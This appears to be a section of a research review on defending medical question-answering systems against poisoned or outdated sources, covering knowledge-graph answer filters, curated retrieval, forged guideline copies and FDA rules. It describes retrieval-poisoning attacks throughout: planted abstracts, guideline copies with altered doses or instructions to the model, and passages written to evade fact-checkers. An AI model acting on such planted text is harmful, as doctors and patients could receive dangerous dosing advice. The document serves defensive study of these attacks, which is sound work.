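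The experiment was too weak to prove that such remedies fail, although TechSpot and Amplyfi present it as proof. The models weren't instruction-tuned, so the instruction to avoid harm was only more text to continue. Retrieval supplied a single abstract, which may not have addressed the false claim. The experiment could also have missed a useful effect, since even a drop from 14 harmful answers in 200 to 7 in 200 would not have been significant under the team's statistical test. The supplement warns that instruction-tuned models might respond differently.

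In the TREC tests and the toaster trials, models mostly followed the documents they were given, so a correct document would probably often override false information learned in training. This remains an inference because neither study used a deliberately corrupted model.

The false warning about velmorax and tersadol would be unusually hard to correct this way. Drug labels list known interactions but rarely name the drugs that are safe to combine. The genuine label therefore wouldn't mention tersadol, so nothing in it would contradict the model's false memory. A stricter system could report only the interactions that appear in the retrieved passages. It would leave out the false warning, but also any true warning that the model remembered and the search missed.

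## Checking answers against drug and disease databases

A check on the finished answer works the same way whether a false claim came from a planted document, poisoned training data or edited weights. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues built a filter that compares a model's answer with a knowledge graph. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages in their test, with an F1 score of 85.7%. The same results imply that it also flagged more than half of the harmless passages.

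Databases are good at narrow lookups. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison on real patients' medication lists, in which established interaction checkers found 280 relevant drug interactions and GPT-4 found 80. Current models would probably find more. GPT-4's results also varied when the researchers repeated a question, a problem that database lookups avoid.

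### From a sentence to a triple

The filter works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 picks out the medical statements in an answer and writes each one as a triple of subject, relation and object.
2. MedCPT, the biomedical embedding model described earlier, finds the closest concepts and relation in the graph. If there is an exact match, the filter ignores the approximate ones.
3. The software looks up whether the graph contains the resulting triple.
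4. If it doesn't, the filter treats the statement as false and flags it. For a statement with a negation, such as "does not treat", it reverses the result.

The graph is a reduced version of BIOS, with 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triples. Software compiled it from PubMed abstracts and full papers, so a fabricated abstract could corrupt it too, as in the Scorpius attack.

Suppose the graph contains the triple "velmorax / may treat / thrombosis", and the answer being checked is "Velmorax treats blood clots and migraine." The first claim becomes "velmorax / treats / blood clots". The embedding model matches "blood clots" to "thrombosis" and "treats" to "may treat", so the software finds the triple and the claim passes. The second claim becomes "velmorax / treats / migraine". The graph contains both the drug and the disease but no treatment link between them, so the filter flags the claim.

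The filter reverses its result for negated claims to fix an error that Alber and colleagues noticed early on. The embedding model matched "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" to "aspirin / may treat / hemorrhagic stroke", which isn't in the graph, so the filter called a true statement false. Reversing the result corrects this, but it also makes the filter accept any negative claim whose positive version is missing from the graph. "Velmorax does not interact with tersadol" would pass if nobody had recorded an interaction, even if a dangerous one existed.

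### How many alarms would be false

According to the paper's supplement, 80.3% of the whole passages that the filter flagged were harmful (its precision), so about one in five was a false alarm. As with Pub-Guard-LLM, the share of false alarms would be much higher where bad items are rarer than in the test. The similar figure of 81.3% in the same table is the share of false triples that the filter caught.

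The supplement doesn't state the filter's false-positive rate, the share of harmless passages it flags, but this can be calculated from the reported accuracy of 78.1% and the other two figures. Of every 1,000 test passages, about 715 must have been harmful and 285 harmless. The filter caught 657 of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 161 of the harmless ones, a false-positive rate of about 56%.

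If p is the share of answers that are poisoned, r the share of those that the filter catches and f the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose one answer in a thousand is poisoned. Among 100,000 answers, the filter would flag 92 of the 100 poisoned ones and about 56,000 of the 99,900 sound ones, so only about one flagged answer in 600 would be poisoned.

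The supplement also reports a version labelled "manual", in which people apparently extracted the triples. Its figures imply a false-positive rate of about 22%, so about one alarm in 240 would be correct. Even a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of sound answers would raise about eleven false alarms for every correct one.

The filter would wrongly flag longer answers more often. The results for single triples imply that it rejected about 48% of the true statements. If one rejected statement is enough to flag an answer, and the errors are independent, an answer with five true statements would pass 4% of the time.

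The errors on real text must come mainly from the extraction step and from facts missing from the graph, rather than from the lookup. When the team skipped extraction and tested triples taken directly from the graph against scrambled ones, the F1 score was 99.3%. The true triples in that test were bound to match because they came from the graph.

NYU Langone describes the filter as fast and easy to run on consumer hardware. The tested version sent every answer to GPT-4 over the internet. A hospital that wanted to keep its answers in-house would need a local model for the extraction, and that model's error rate might differ from GPT-4's.

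### What a missing match means

Alber and colleagues' filter treats a claim with no match as false, so it wrongly flags true claims that its database lacks. They also tried the filter with UMLS, a US government resource that links more than 200 medical vocabularies. UMLS contained only about 11% of the true relationships in their test, and they found no path in it from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. By the same calculation as before, this version flagged about nine in ten harmless passages.

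*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* reports better results with UMLS. Its checker, FAITH, follows chains of links between terms instead of requiring a direct link. A claim scores higher when the chain is short and its links are close in meaning to the claim. If FAITH can't find one of the claim's terms, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score. On answers to 16 questions, its scores correlated at 0.70 with clinicians' ratings. It was worse at finding the claim that clinicians considered most wrong, with a precision of 65% and a recall of 59%.

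Leaving out unverifiable claims avoids many false alarms, but an answer could then score well on its general statements about kidney disease while its claim about velmorax goes unchecked.

*MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) checks each claim against both a graph and the retrieved passages. A false claim backed by a planted document easily passes the text check, because the document was written to support it. The graph can overrule the text only when the text check's confidence is above 0.70 and the graph's score for the claim is below 0.30. In one example, the retrieved text seemed to support giving aspirin to children with viral infections, a practice that can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness. The text check gave the claim 0.93 and the graph gave it 0.05, for a combined score of 0.18.

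Ji and colleagues compared two graphs. DRKG, built for finding new uses for drugs, covered 62.7% of the pairs of terms in the claims, while BioPortal, which includes the US standard list of drug names, RxNorm, covered 94.2%. The checker classed 29.2% of claims as contradicted with the text check alone, 34.2% with DRKG and 25.2% with BioPortal. The team attributes the increase with DRKG to gaps in its coverage, which made missing facts look like contradictions. This is plausible, but the checker also used a different scoring method for each graph, and DRKG halved the rate for one of the three answering models.

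If the graph doesn't contain the drug, this checker relies on the text alone, so for a drug as new as velmorax, it would accept the planted abstract.

*Trust but Verify* (Osama, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends a drug, extracts its name and searches the web for a ban or withdrawal. If it finds one, it tries another option, up to three times, and then declines to answer. If it finds no ban or withdrawal, it marks the drug as safe. The team tested five open models on 103 questions built from DrugBank, an expert-maintained drug database. The check cut recommendations of banned or withdrawn drugs by about 53%.

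In all 103 questions, the expected answer was a drug that regulators had withdrawn, banned or given their strongest warning, so the test doesn't measure how often the system would reject a good drug. The system also checks only a drug's legal status, so it would approve velmorax at any dose.

### Doses, exceptions and missing warnings

The filter by Alber and colleagues would do no better with the planted dose of 40 mg, because the relations listed in their supplement, such as "may treat" and "interacts with", don't include numbers. The filter might skip a statement about a dose or flag it for lack of a match, but it would treat 4 mg and 40 mg the same way.

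Dose limits need rules with conditions, which the system in *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps in ordinary database tables. It uses a graph for interactions and allergies. Each dose rule can state the ages, weights or levels of kidney function to which it applies. Fixed code, not a language model, writes the database query. If the patient's kidney function isn't on record, the system reports that it's missing instead of assuming a value. In tests on real hospital prescriptions, the system's F1 score was 13.4% higher than that of traditional rule-based software.

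When the system finds no rule for a patient's exact condition, it falls back on a more general one and eventually on the standard adult dose. If the table lacked velmorax's dose limit for kidney disease, the system could approve a dose that is safe for most adults but not for this patient. The test also used ordinary prescriptions rather than answers that someone had tried to corrupt.

Filling such tables accurately is difficult. US drug labels average about 7,700 tokens in *FDARxBench* (2026), a set of questions about 700 labels, and their sections vary by manufacturer and over time. For *SIDEKICK*, Ashhad et al. (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract each drug's uses, contraindications and side effects from its label. They didn't instruct the model to extract doses, and they told it to keep names as short and simple as possible, so "severe kidney disease" could easily become "kidney disease".

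Drug names also cause errors. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) describes an expert's audit of 565 rules that language models had extracted from guidelines. About a fifth of the errors involved misidentified drugs, including brand names that the software failed to match to RxNorm.

A short list written by hand avoids some of these problems. *MDIA* (2026) describes one that pairs drugs with conditions in which they are dangerous, such as the diarrhoea medicine loperamide for a patient with a fever. Such a list should raise few false alarms, but it can catch only the combinations on it.

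Facts missing from a graph could even make a filter remove good advice. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) reports that general prose mentions a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits, while US drug labels don't have this imbalance. A graph extracted from abstracts may well lack many warnings. If it didn't record that patients with a stomach ulcer must not take velmorax, the filter would flag an answer that gave this true warning. It would pass an answer that omitted the warning, because it checks only what the answer contains. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions of this kind.

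### Checking passages before the model reads them

A system can also check the retrieved passages and drop suspicious ones before the model reads them. A false alarm then does less harm, because the system can use the next passage without interrupting a doctor. But a strict graph filter would also drop genuine new findings, because an older graph doesn't contain them.

Answers still need checking even when the retrieved passages have been checked, because a model can ignore a correct passage. Osama and colleagues gave four ChatGPT and Gemini models, with web search switched on, two questions about medical conditions, each with a withdrawn drug among the answer options. In one case, GPT-5.3 chose the drug even though its search results mentioned the withdrawal. This shows that the failure can happen, but two questions are too few to measure how often.

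Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026), in *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, tested a way to decide for each question whether to use the supplied text. A language model, not a database, judges the passages. Their benchmark has seven families of attack in two channels:

- In the evidence channel, a false passage cites an outdated guideline, confuses the disease with a similar one, reverses a contraindication or selectively supports a wrong option.
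- In the reasoning channel, the model receives a flawed chain of reasoning. The chain may contain a plausible error, settle on a diagnosis too early, or start near the right answer and talk itself out of it.

A language model wrote the attacks, and a medically trained reviewer checked 196 of them. The reviewer found 93.9% at least partly plausible, subtle and supportive of a wrong answer, although 13 supported the right one. When models simply used the false passages, their accuracy fell from 85.7% to 33.3%.

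The system, Med-TrustRouter, prepares five candidate answers. One comes from the model's memory, one uses the passage, one reviews the supplied reasoning, one comes from a second model that checks the first answer, and one reconciles the passage with what the model recalls. A separate judge then rates whether the passage is trustworthy. If it is, the system picks one of the two answers based directly on the supplied text. Otherwise, it gives each candidate a score:

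score = estimated gain in accuracy over the memory answer − 0.25 × uncertainty of that estimate

The system keeps the answer from memory unless another candidate beats it by a set margin and the estimate is certain enough. Zhang and colleagues trained this selection step on questions with known answers and left the language models unchanged.

The table compares it with two of its own candidates and two earlier methods for handling unreliable passages. Each figure is the share of 2,377 test questions answered correctly.

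| Test set | Memory only | Uses the passage | InstructRAG | Astute RAG | Med-TrustRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned passages | 86% | 55% | 91% | 91% | 88% |
| Poisoned passages, harder questions | 73% | 34% | 69% | 65% | 68% |
| Poisoned reasoning | 89% | 52% | 88% | 92% | 89% |
| Poisoned reasoning, harder questions | 68% | 22% | 55% | 65% | 71% |
| Clean, MedQA | 86% | 87% | 92% | 89% | 89% |
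| Clean, MedMCQA | 75% | 75% | 79% | 77% | 75% |
| Clean, PubMedQA | 48% | 70% | 72% | 55% | 71% |
| Average | 75% | 56% | 78% | 76% | 79% |

Med-TrustRouter's average is only slightly above InstructRAG's, and the difference could be due to chance. Its main advantage is that it did not do very badly on any set. Its lowest score was 69.2%, averaged over five runs, while both earlier methods fell to about 55% on one of the sets.

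More than four fifths of the system's gain over the memory answer comes from PubMedQA, whose questions are about specific studies, so the model needs the abstract. On poisoned passages, the system did slightly better than memory in one set and slightly worse in the other, by four questions out of 85. It therefore lets a model benefit from good evidence with little harm from bad evidence, but it doesn't make poisoned evidence useful.

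The judge recognised 92% to 93% of the poisoned material during development. In the final test it accepted about 99% of the PubMedQA abstracts, a false-alarm rate of about 1%, compared with 56% for the graph filter. But the PubMedQA abstracts come from genuine papers and the poisoned passages are all machine-written, so the judge may have been partly distinguishing machine-written text from real abstracts. The judge was also instructed not to reject an abstract just because its result is narrow or surprising, which suits PubMedQA well. A genuine velmorax abstract with one altered number would be a harder test.

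The fallback is also weakest for new drugs. If the judge rejects the planted abstract, the system tends to rely on what the model learned in training, which includes nothing about velmorax. The whole process takes about 5.8 model calls and costs about 0.7 cents per question, which a hospital can probably afford.

### Attacks written to pass the check

The falsehoods in the database tests weren't designed to get past a database. An attacker who knew how a filter worked could choose a kind of claim it can't represent. For example, the filter by Alber and colleagues can't represent a wrong dose.

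*ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on checkers that search for their own evidence. Its planted passages reversed the checkers' verdicts in 86% of attempts on average, across general, scientific, climate and health claims. A check against a fixed drug database should be harder to evade, because the attacker would have to change the database or find a gap in it. But none of the studies of database checks described here reports a test against documents written to pass the check, so their detection rates apply only to errors that were not designed to avoid detection.

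Checking only the doses and contraindications in an answer against the drug's current label may be more practical than filtering every medical statement. The software could show the doctor the relevant line of the label when the answer differs from it. This would catch the 40 mg dose of velmorax, provided someone had already loaded the drug's three-month-old label. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* outlines a similar verifier for safety answers, but its full system is still a plan.

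## Restricting retrieval to guidelines, drug labels and formularies

A hospital could let its question-answering system search only curated sources, which are collections whose contents a responsible body chooses and reviews, such as guidelines, drug labels or a formulary (a reference work on prescribing). This restriction leaves an attacker far fewer places to plant a document, but it gives little protection once a false one gets in. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) showed 21 models a genuine guideline excerpt and a falsified copy. The models picked the falsified copy in 40.6% of 10,500 choices.

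### Who writes and checks these sources

The British National Formulary (BNF) is the standard UK reference on prescribing. According to Pharmaceutical Press' *About BNF + BNFC*, a clinical writer drafts each change, usually starting from the manufacturer's licensed product information or a published guideline. A second writer reviews the draft and its sources, and a third, more experienced person approves it. Gardner (2025), in *Development of a BNF drug monograph*, adds that a fourth writer checks any new or changed dose. A committee of doctors, pharmacists, nurses and lay members reviews the more complex or contentious changes.

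Suppose someone writes to the BNF claiming that the maximum dose of velmorax in kidney disease should be 40 mg. The editors follow up on readers' messages, so this could start a review, but the writers would check the product information, find 4 mg and leave the entry unchanged. To change it, the attacker would also have to corrupt the product information. A new drug may have few other sources to check, so four careful people could all approve a dose that the manufacturer had got wrong.

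DailyMed is the US government's website of drug labels, but companies submit its contents. According to a warning on the site, the US drug regulator, the FDA, may not have verified the text, and the library that runs the site doesn't review it before publication. The site also carries labels for dietary supplements, cosmetics and unapproved drugs. A hospital that indexed all of it as "official labels" would give a supplement seller's text the same standing as the label of an approved drug. The FDA keeps the approved text in a separate database, Drugs@FDA.

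| Source | Who writes it | Check before publication | How an outsider could influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guideline | An expert panel | Committee review, often with public comment on a draft | Publish a misleading study, or comment on the draft |
| DailyMed label | The company that sells the product | Possibly none | Gain access to the company's submissions |
| BNF entry | Clinical writers | Three people, or four for a dose | Corrupt the product information or a guideline |
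| PubMed abstract | Researchers | The journal's peer review, which varies widely | Get a false paper published |
| Preprint | Anyone with a manuscript | Basic screening | Upload a false manuscript |
| Web page | Anyone | None | Publish a page |

Guidelines, drug labels and formularies have fewer writers than the other three kinds of source, and it is clear who is responsible for each. That should also make errors easier to correct. The BNF updates its online edition every month, whereas the preprint server took 23 months to withdraw *Bixonimania*. But the BNF aims to reconsider each recommendation only every three to four years, so an error that nobody reports could last that long.

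### A forged guideline beside the real one

The BNF's four checks don't protect a hospital's copy of it. An employee, a supplier or someone with a stolen password could add a file to the hospital's search collection. The file might be disguised as an update to a genuine guideline, like the false notes that Lee and colleagues attached to real studies. The retriever would rank the file by its words, as in Xian and colleagues' tests on reviewed collections.

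Omar and colleagues tested whether a model would detect such a forgery. They wrote 500 emergency and hospital cases, which a physician reviewed. For each case, they gave the model a guideline excerpt and a copy with one harmful or suspicious change, and the model had to choose the more trustworthy version.

| Change in the false copy | How often models chose it |
|---|---|
| Drug warning removed | 62% |
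| Allergy information removed | 55% |
| Contraindication removed | 55% |
| Dose altered | 54% |
| Wrong patient group | 50% |
| False mark of authority added | 47% |
| Recommendation reversed | 44% |
| Instruction to the model added | 44% |
| Invented citation added | 39% |
| Marked as an archived version | 12% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the models had essentially no ability to tell a genuine dose from an altered one. In two thirds of their wrong choices, they described the excerpts as equivalent. The rates in the table are approximate because the underlying counts add up to 12,002 choices, more than the study contained.

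The models' choices depended more on the order of the excerpts than on their content. Models chose correctly 82% of the time when the genuine excerpt came first, but only 37% of the time when the false one did. Order had made little difference in the TREC tests, perhaps because those documents clearly contradicted each other. When two texts are almost identical, a model that misses the changed line has little except their order to distinguish them, which favours an attacker whose document ranks first.

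The models had to pick one excerpt and couldn't report a conflict to the doctor, so the test is harsher than ordinary RAG in that respect. But they were also instructed to judge which source to trust, an advantage they would lack in practice. The study dates from February 2026 and did not test any defences.

### Old versions and unofficial copies

A genuine guideline can do the same harm as a forgery once its publisher has replaced it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, 2026) collected 1,709 changes to guideline recommendations and gave 14 models the old recommendation together with text from the new guideline. A search collection that holds both versions could give a model a similar mixture.

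The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes, but only 77.9% of its answers included everything important about the new recommendation. Its answers were clinically correct 91.6% of the time, so many of the incomplete ones were still acceptable. The much smaller Qwen3-4B fully applied 58.5% of the changes. Telling it to prioritise the new text cut the share of answers that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not clearly increase the share of complete answers.

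Removing old versions from the search is therefore safer than relying on the model to ignore them. DailyMed makes this fairly easy because all versions of a label share one permanent identifier, the Set ID, so a system can keep only the latest. Saved PDFs are harder to handle. In the test by Omar and colleagues, models usually avoided excerpts marked as archived, but a PDF saved two years ago normally has no such mark because it was current when downloaded. The same problem affects copies on other websites, as the retracted tamoxifen study in SciSpace showed.

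### When the curated set has no answer

Guidelines cover new drugs and rare diseases least well. Velmorax has a label, but guideline panels are unlikely to have considered it within three months of its licence. If a doctor asks whether it is safe with tersadol and the label doesn't mention the combination, the system can decline to answer or widen its search.

Searching the open web when the guidelines don't cover a question brings back the weaknesses that curation removed, and does so where genuine documents are scarcest. An attacker would only need to publish a false page on such a question, without altering the guidelines.

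A compromise is to search the curated material first and keep anything else separate. *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (2026) describes a long COVID chatbot that anchors its answers in expert consensus and also draws on newer research. GPT-4o gave the chatbot's answers to 50 questions an average score of 4.31 out of 5, negligibly higher than the 4.27 it gave OpenEvidence's. Three of OpenEvidence's answers received the lowest possible score on at least one measure, while none of the chatbot's did. These results suggest that the design need not lower answer quality, but nobody planted false documents in either collection.

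Uploads bypass the restriction, because the model reads whatever a doctor attaches. The software could answer questions about doses and contraindications using only the drug label and formulary, and show the doctor any other material marked as unverified.

### What OpenEvidence and UpToDate search

Wolters Kluwer's *Fast, trusted clinical AI answers* describes the widely used clinical tool UpToDate Expert AI as drawing exclusively on UpToDate, a reference work by more than 7,600 clinical experts. The tool's answers link to the UpToDate articles they draw on, and its dosing information comes from UpToDate and Lexidrug, the company's drug reference.

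OpenEvidence searches a much larger collection, with millions of research papers, guidelines, regulatory documents and reference works, according to its *Why Was This Source Cited?*. It labels some citations "Highly Relevant", "Top Journal" or "New Research". These labels help a doctor judge a source, but a false abstract about velmorax could qualify for "Highly Relevant" and "New Research", since it would address the question and be less than a year old.

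A false paper could therefore reach OpenEvidence's answers if a journal that the system searches published it. To reach UpToDate's answers, it would also have to convince an UpToDate author. That makes poisoning harder, but authors can make mistakes, as the bixonimania citation in Cureus showed. Neither company explains in its description how it would find a planted document.

In their library review *OpenEvidence*, Martyniuk and McNeil asked OpenEvidence's in-depth research feature the same question about cervical screening twice, a month apart. The first answer had 13 references and the second had 23. UpToDate's article on the subject had 74 references, listed its authors and their disclosures, and had last been updated about three weeks before the first OpenEvidence answer. According to Quinnipiac University's library guide, many of OpenEvidence's sources have passed peer review, but its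 answers have not.

OpenEvidence's sources also lean towards the United States, which accounted for 12 of the 13 references in the first answer. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries rated about 88% of its answers as completely or almost entirely accurate, and answers for US users followed local guidelines more closely. A doctor in Kenya using a curated collection can get a genuine recommendation that doesn't suit the patients or the drugs available there.

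### Does a curated collection give better answers?

Two studies from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about these tools. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 US physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. The systems were OpenEvidence and three general models with web search: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 24.7 percentage points on accuracy and 38.8 points on source quality.

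In the main analysis, however, the physicians saw the answers without their citations, so they judged the sources by how the text described them. The results were similar for a smaller group that saw the citations. OpenEvidence ran the survey, the questions came from its own users, and only 1.8% of the physicians contacted responded. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred it, though less strongly.

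The other study, by Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, found that general models beat both OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the study used 500 benchmark questions judged by AI models and 100 real clinical questions judged by 12 physicians. OpenEvidence objected that general models might have learned the benchmark answers in training, and accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann stands by the study and says the team followed the disclosure rules. The first objection is reasonable but doesn't explain the result on the 100 real questions, which two outside experts considered the most compelling part.

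Both studies compared whole products, which differ in their models, instructions and answer length as well as in the corpus they search, so neither can show how much the corpus contributes. A better test would keep the model and retriever the same and change only the corpus, then measure how often the system had no answer and how quickly its answers reflected new evidence.

Studies that add a guideline to a model with no retrieval are more controlled but address a narrower question. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* did this with a German guideline on jaw and facial surgery. Retrieval cut the share of answers with invented content from 42% to 4%, as counted by an automated judge. Accuracy rose by 0.64 points on the judge's scale, mostly because the weaker models improved.

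*Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a system that searches guidelines from NICE, which writes them for England's health service. *MDIA* cites 99.5% faithfulness and 67% fewer unsafe responses for a NICE-guideline system, probably the same one. Faithfulness only measures whether answers follow the retrieved text, so a system that repeated a forged guideline could also score 99.5%.

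### Signatures, citations and independent sources

Publishers can sign their documents digitally to help keep out forgeries. The publisher uses a secret key to calculate a code from the file, and the hospital's software checks the code with a matching public key. If anyone changes 4 mg to 40 mg, the check fails. Signatures therefore keep out altered and unofficial copies, provided the system rejects unsigned files. A signature can't show that the original was right, and an attacker who controls the publisher's signing account can sign a false label. An old version's signature also stays valid, so the software must check that the document is current.

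None of the studies described here measured how much signatures reduce successful poisoning. The test by Omar and colleagues suggests why software should do the checking. Models chose copies with invented citations and false marks of authority 39% and 47% of the time, although anyone could have looked up the citations.

Software can also control citations. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a system that divides the American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards into 382 passages and stores the source, section and page of each. The system attaches these details to every recommendation it bases on the standards, and gives anything else as general advice without a citation. This should prevent invented references, and it makes a false passage easier to trace. But if someone had changed a dose in the file before the system divided it, the system would still cite the correct page number for the false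 dose.

Ranking documents by source did little to counter poisoning in the experiment by Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon. Requiring agreement between sources looks more promising, because AI agents trusted a poisoned code database far less when they could compare it with other sources.

In medicine, sources that look independent often have a common origin. The BNF's dose for velmorax probably comes from the manufacturer's product information, so its agreement with the label adds little. The BNF marks recommendations that rely on the manufacturer's information, and software could avoid counting those as a second source. For a new drug, a strict rule requiring two independent sources might stop the system from giving any dose.

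### Accurate sources, misleading answers

A system can select badly from genuine documents. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* that an answer can leave a patient with a false impression even if every sentence in it is accurate. They sent 178 searches to Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity.

Thirteen of the searches named a diagnosis that doctors dispute. Both systems mentioned the dispute every time they answered. When the researchers asked for the symptoms instead, Google mentioned the dispute in 56% of answers and Perplexity in 69%. The symptom question assumed that the condition existed, and the systems often answered as if it did, even when their sources questioned it.

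The researchers also asked why each of 28 procedures was safe, and then why it was dangerous. Of the pages cited across the two answers, an average of only 16% appeared in both for Google and 31% for Perplexity. When the researchers asked about complications, 4% of Google's answers and 5% of Perplexity's gave any figures on how often complications occur. One Google answer stated that many patients choose a double mastectomy to keep cancer from returning, but according to the page it cited, the operation offers no more protection than less extensive surgery, except for some high-risk patients.

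These systems searched the open web in early 2025. Limiting them to curated sources would have prevented some of the failures, such as citing advertisements without identifying them as advertisements, but not the mastectomy answer, because its source was sound. A system that searched only velmorax's genuine label could make the same kind of mistake by quoting the usual adult dose and missing the passage on kidney disease.

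Wong and colleagues consider the objection that a search engine should answer exactly what people ask, since a patient who asks about complications may already know the benefits. They reply that people tend to look for information that confirms what they believe, and that one-sided answers make this worse. They concede that an ordinary list of links was safer than the AI answers they tested. They propose, but did not test, systems that account for why someone is asking and what a source was meant to convey.

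### What the FDA expects

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. Among other conditions, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software (Haynes Boone, *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*). The exemption covers advice to health professionals, so it doesn't settle whether a chatbot that advises patients is regulated as a medical device.

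Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists software "not derived from well-understood and accepted sources" among the FDA's examples of regulated devices, which gives developers a reason to prefer guidelines and labels to the open web. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't address tools that rely on emerging evidence, which is often all there is for a new drug.

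The independent-review condition gives limited protection against poisoning. A doctor who follows a citation to a forged guideline has reviewed the basis for the advice and may still be deceived, as the German physicians were by false abstracts. In an emergency, the doctor may not have time to check the citation. The FDA says that software for time-critical decisions may fail this condition, which would make it a regulated device.

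Rules also vary by country. Wolters Kluwer offers UpToDate Expert AI as a decision-support tool in the United States but only as a reference tool in some other places. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, recommend that hospitals check which sources a product uses and also test whether it finds the right passages, whether those passages are current and whether its citations support its answers. For higher-risk uses such as dosing, they also recommend running the system silently on real cases before anyone sees its advice.

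Keeping sources current is difficult even for regulatory documents. The FDA issued its guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. Cooley's article, from 20 January, describes the first version. A system that indexed the guidance in mid-January would have needed an update within weeks to avoid citing a superseded official document.
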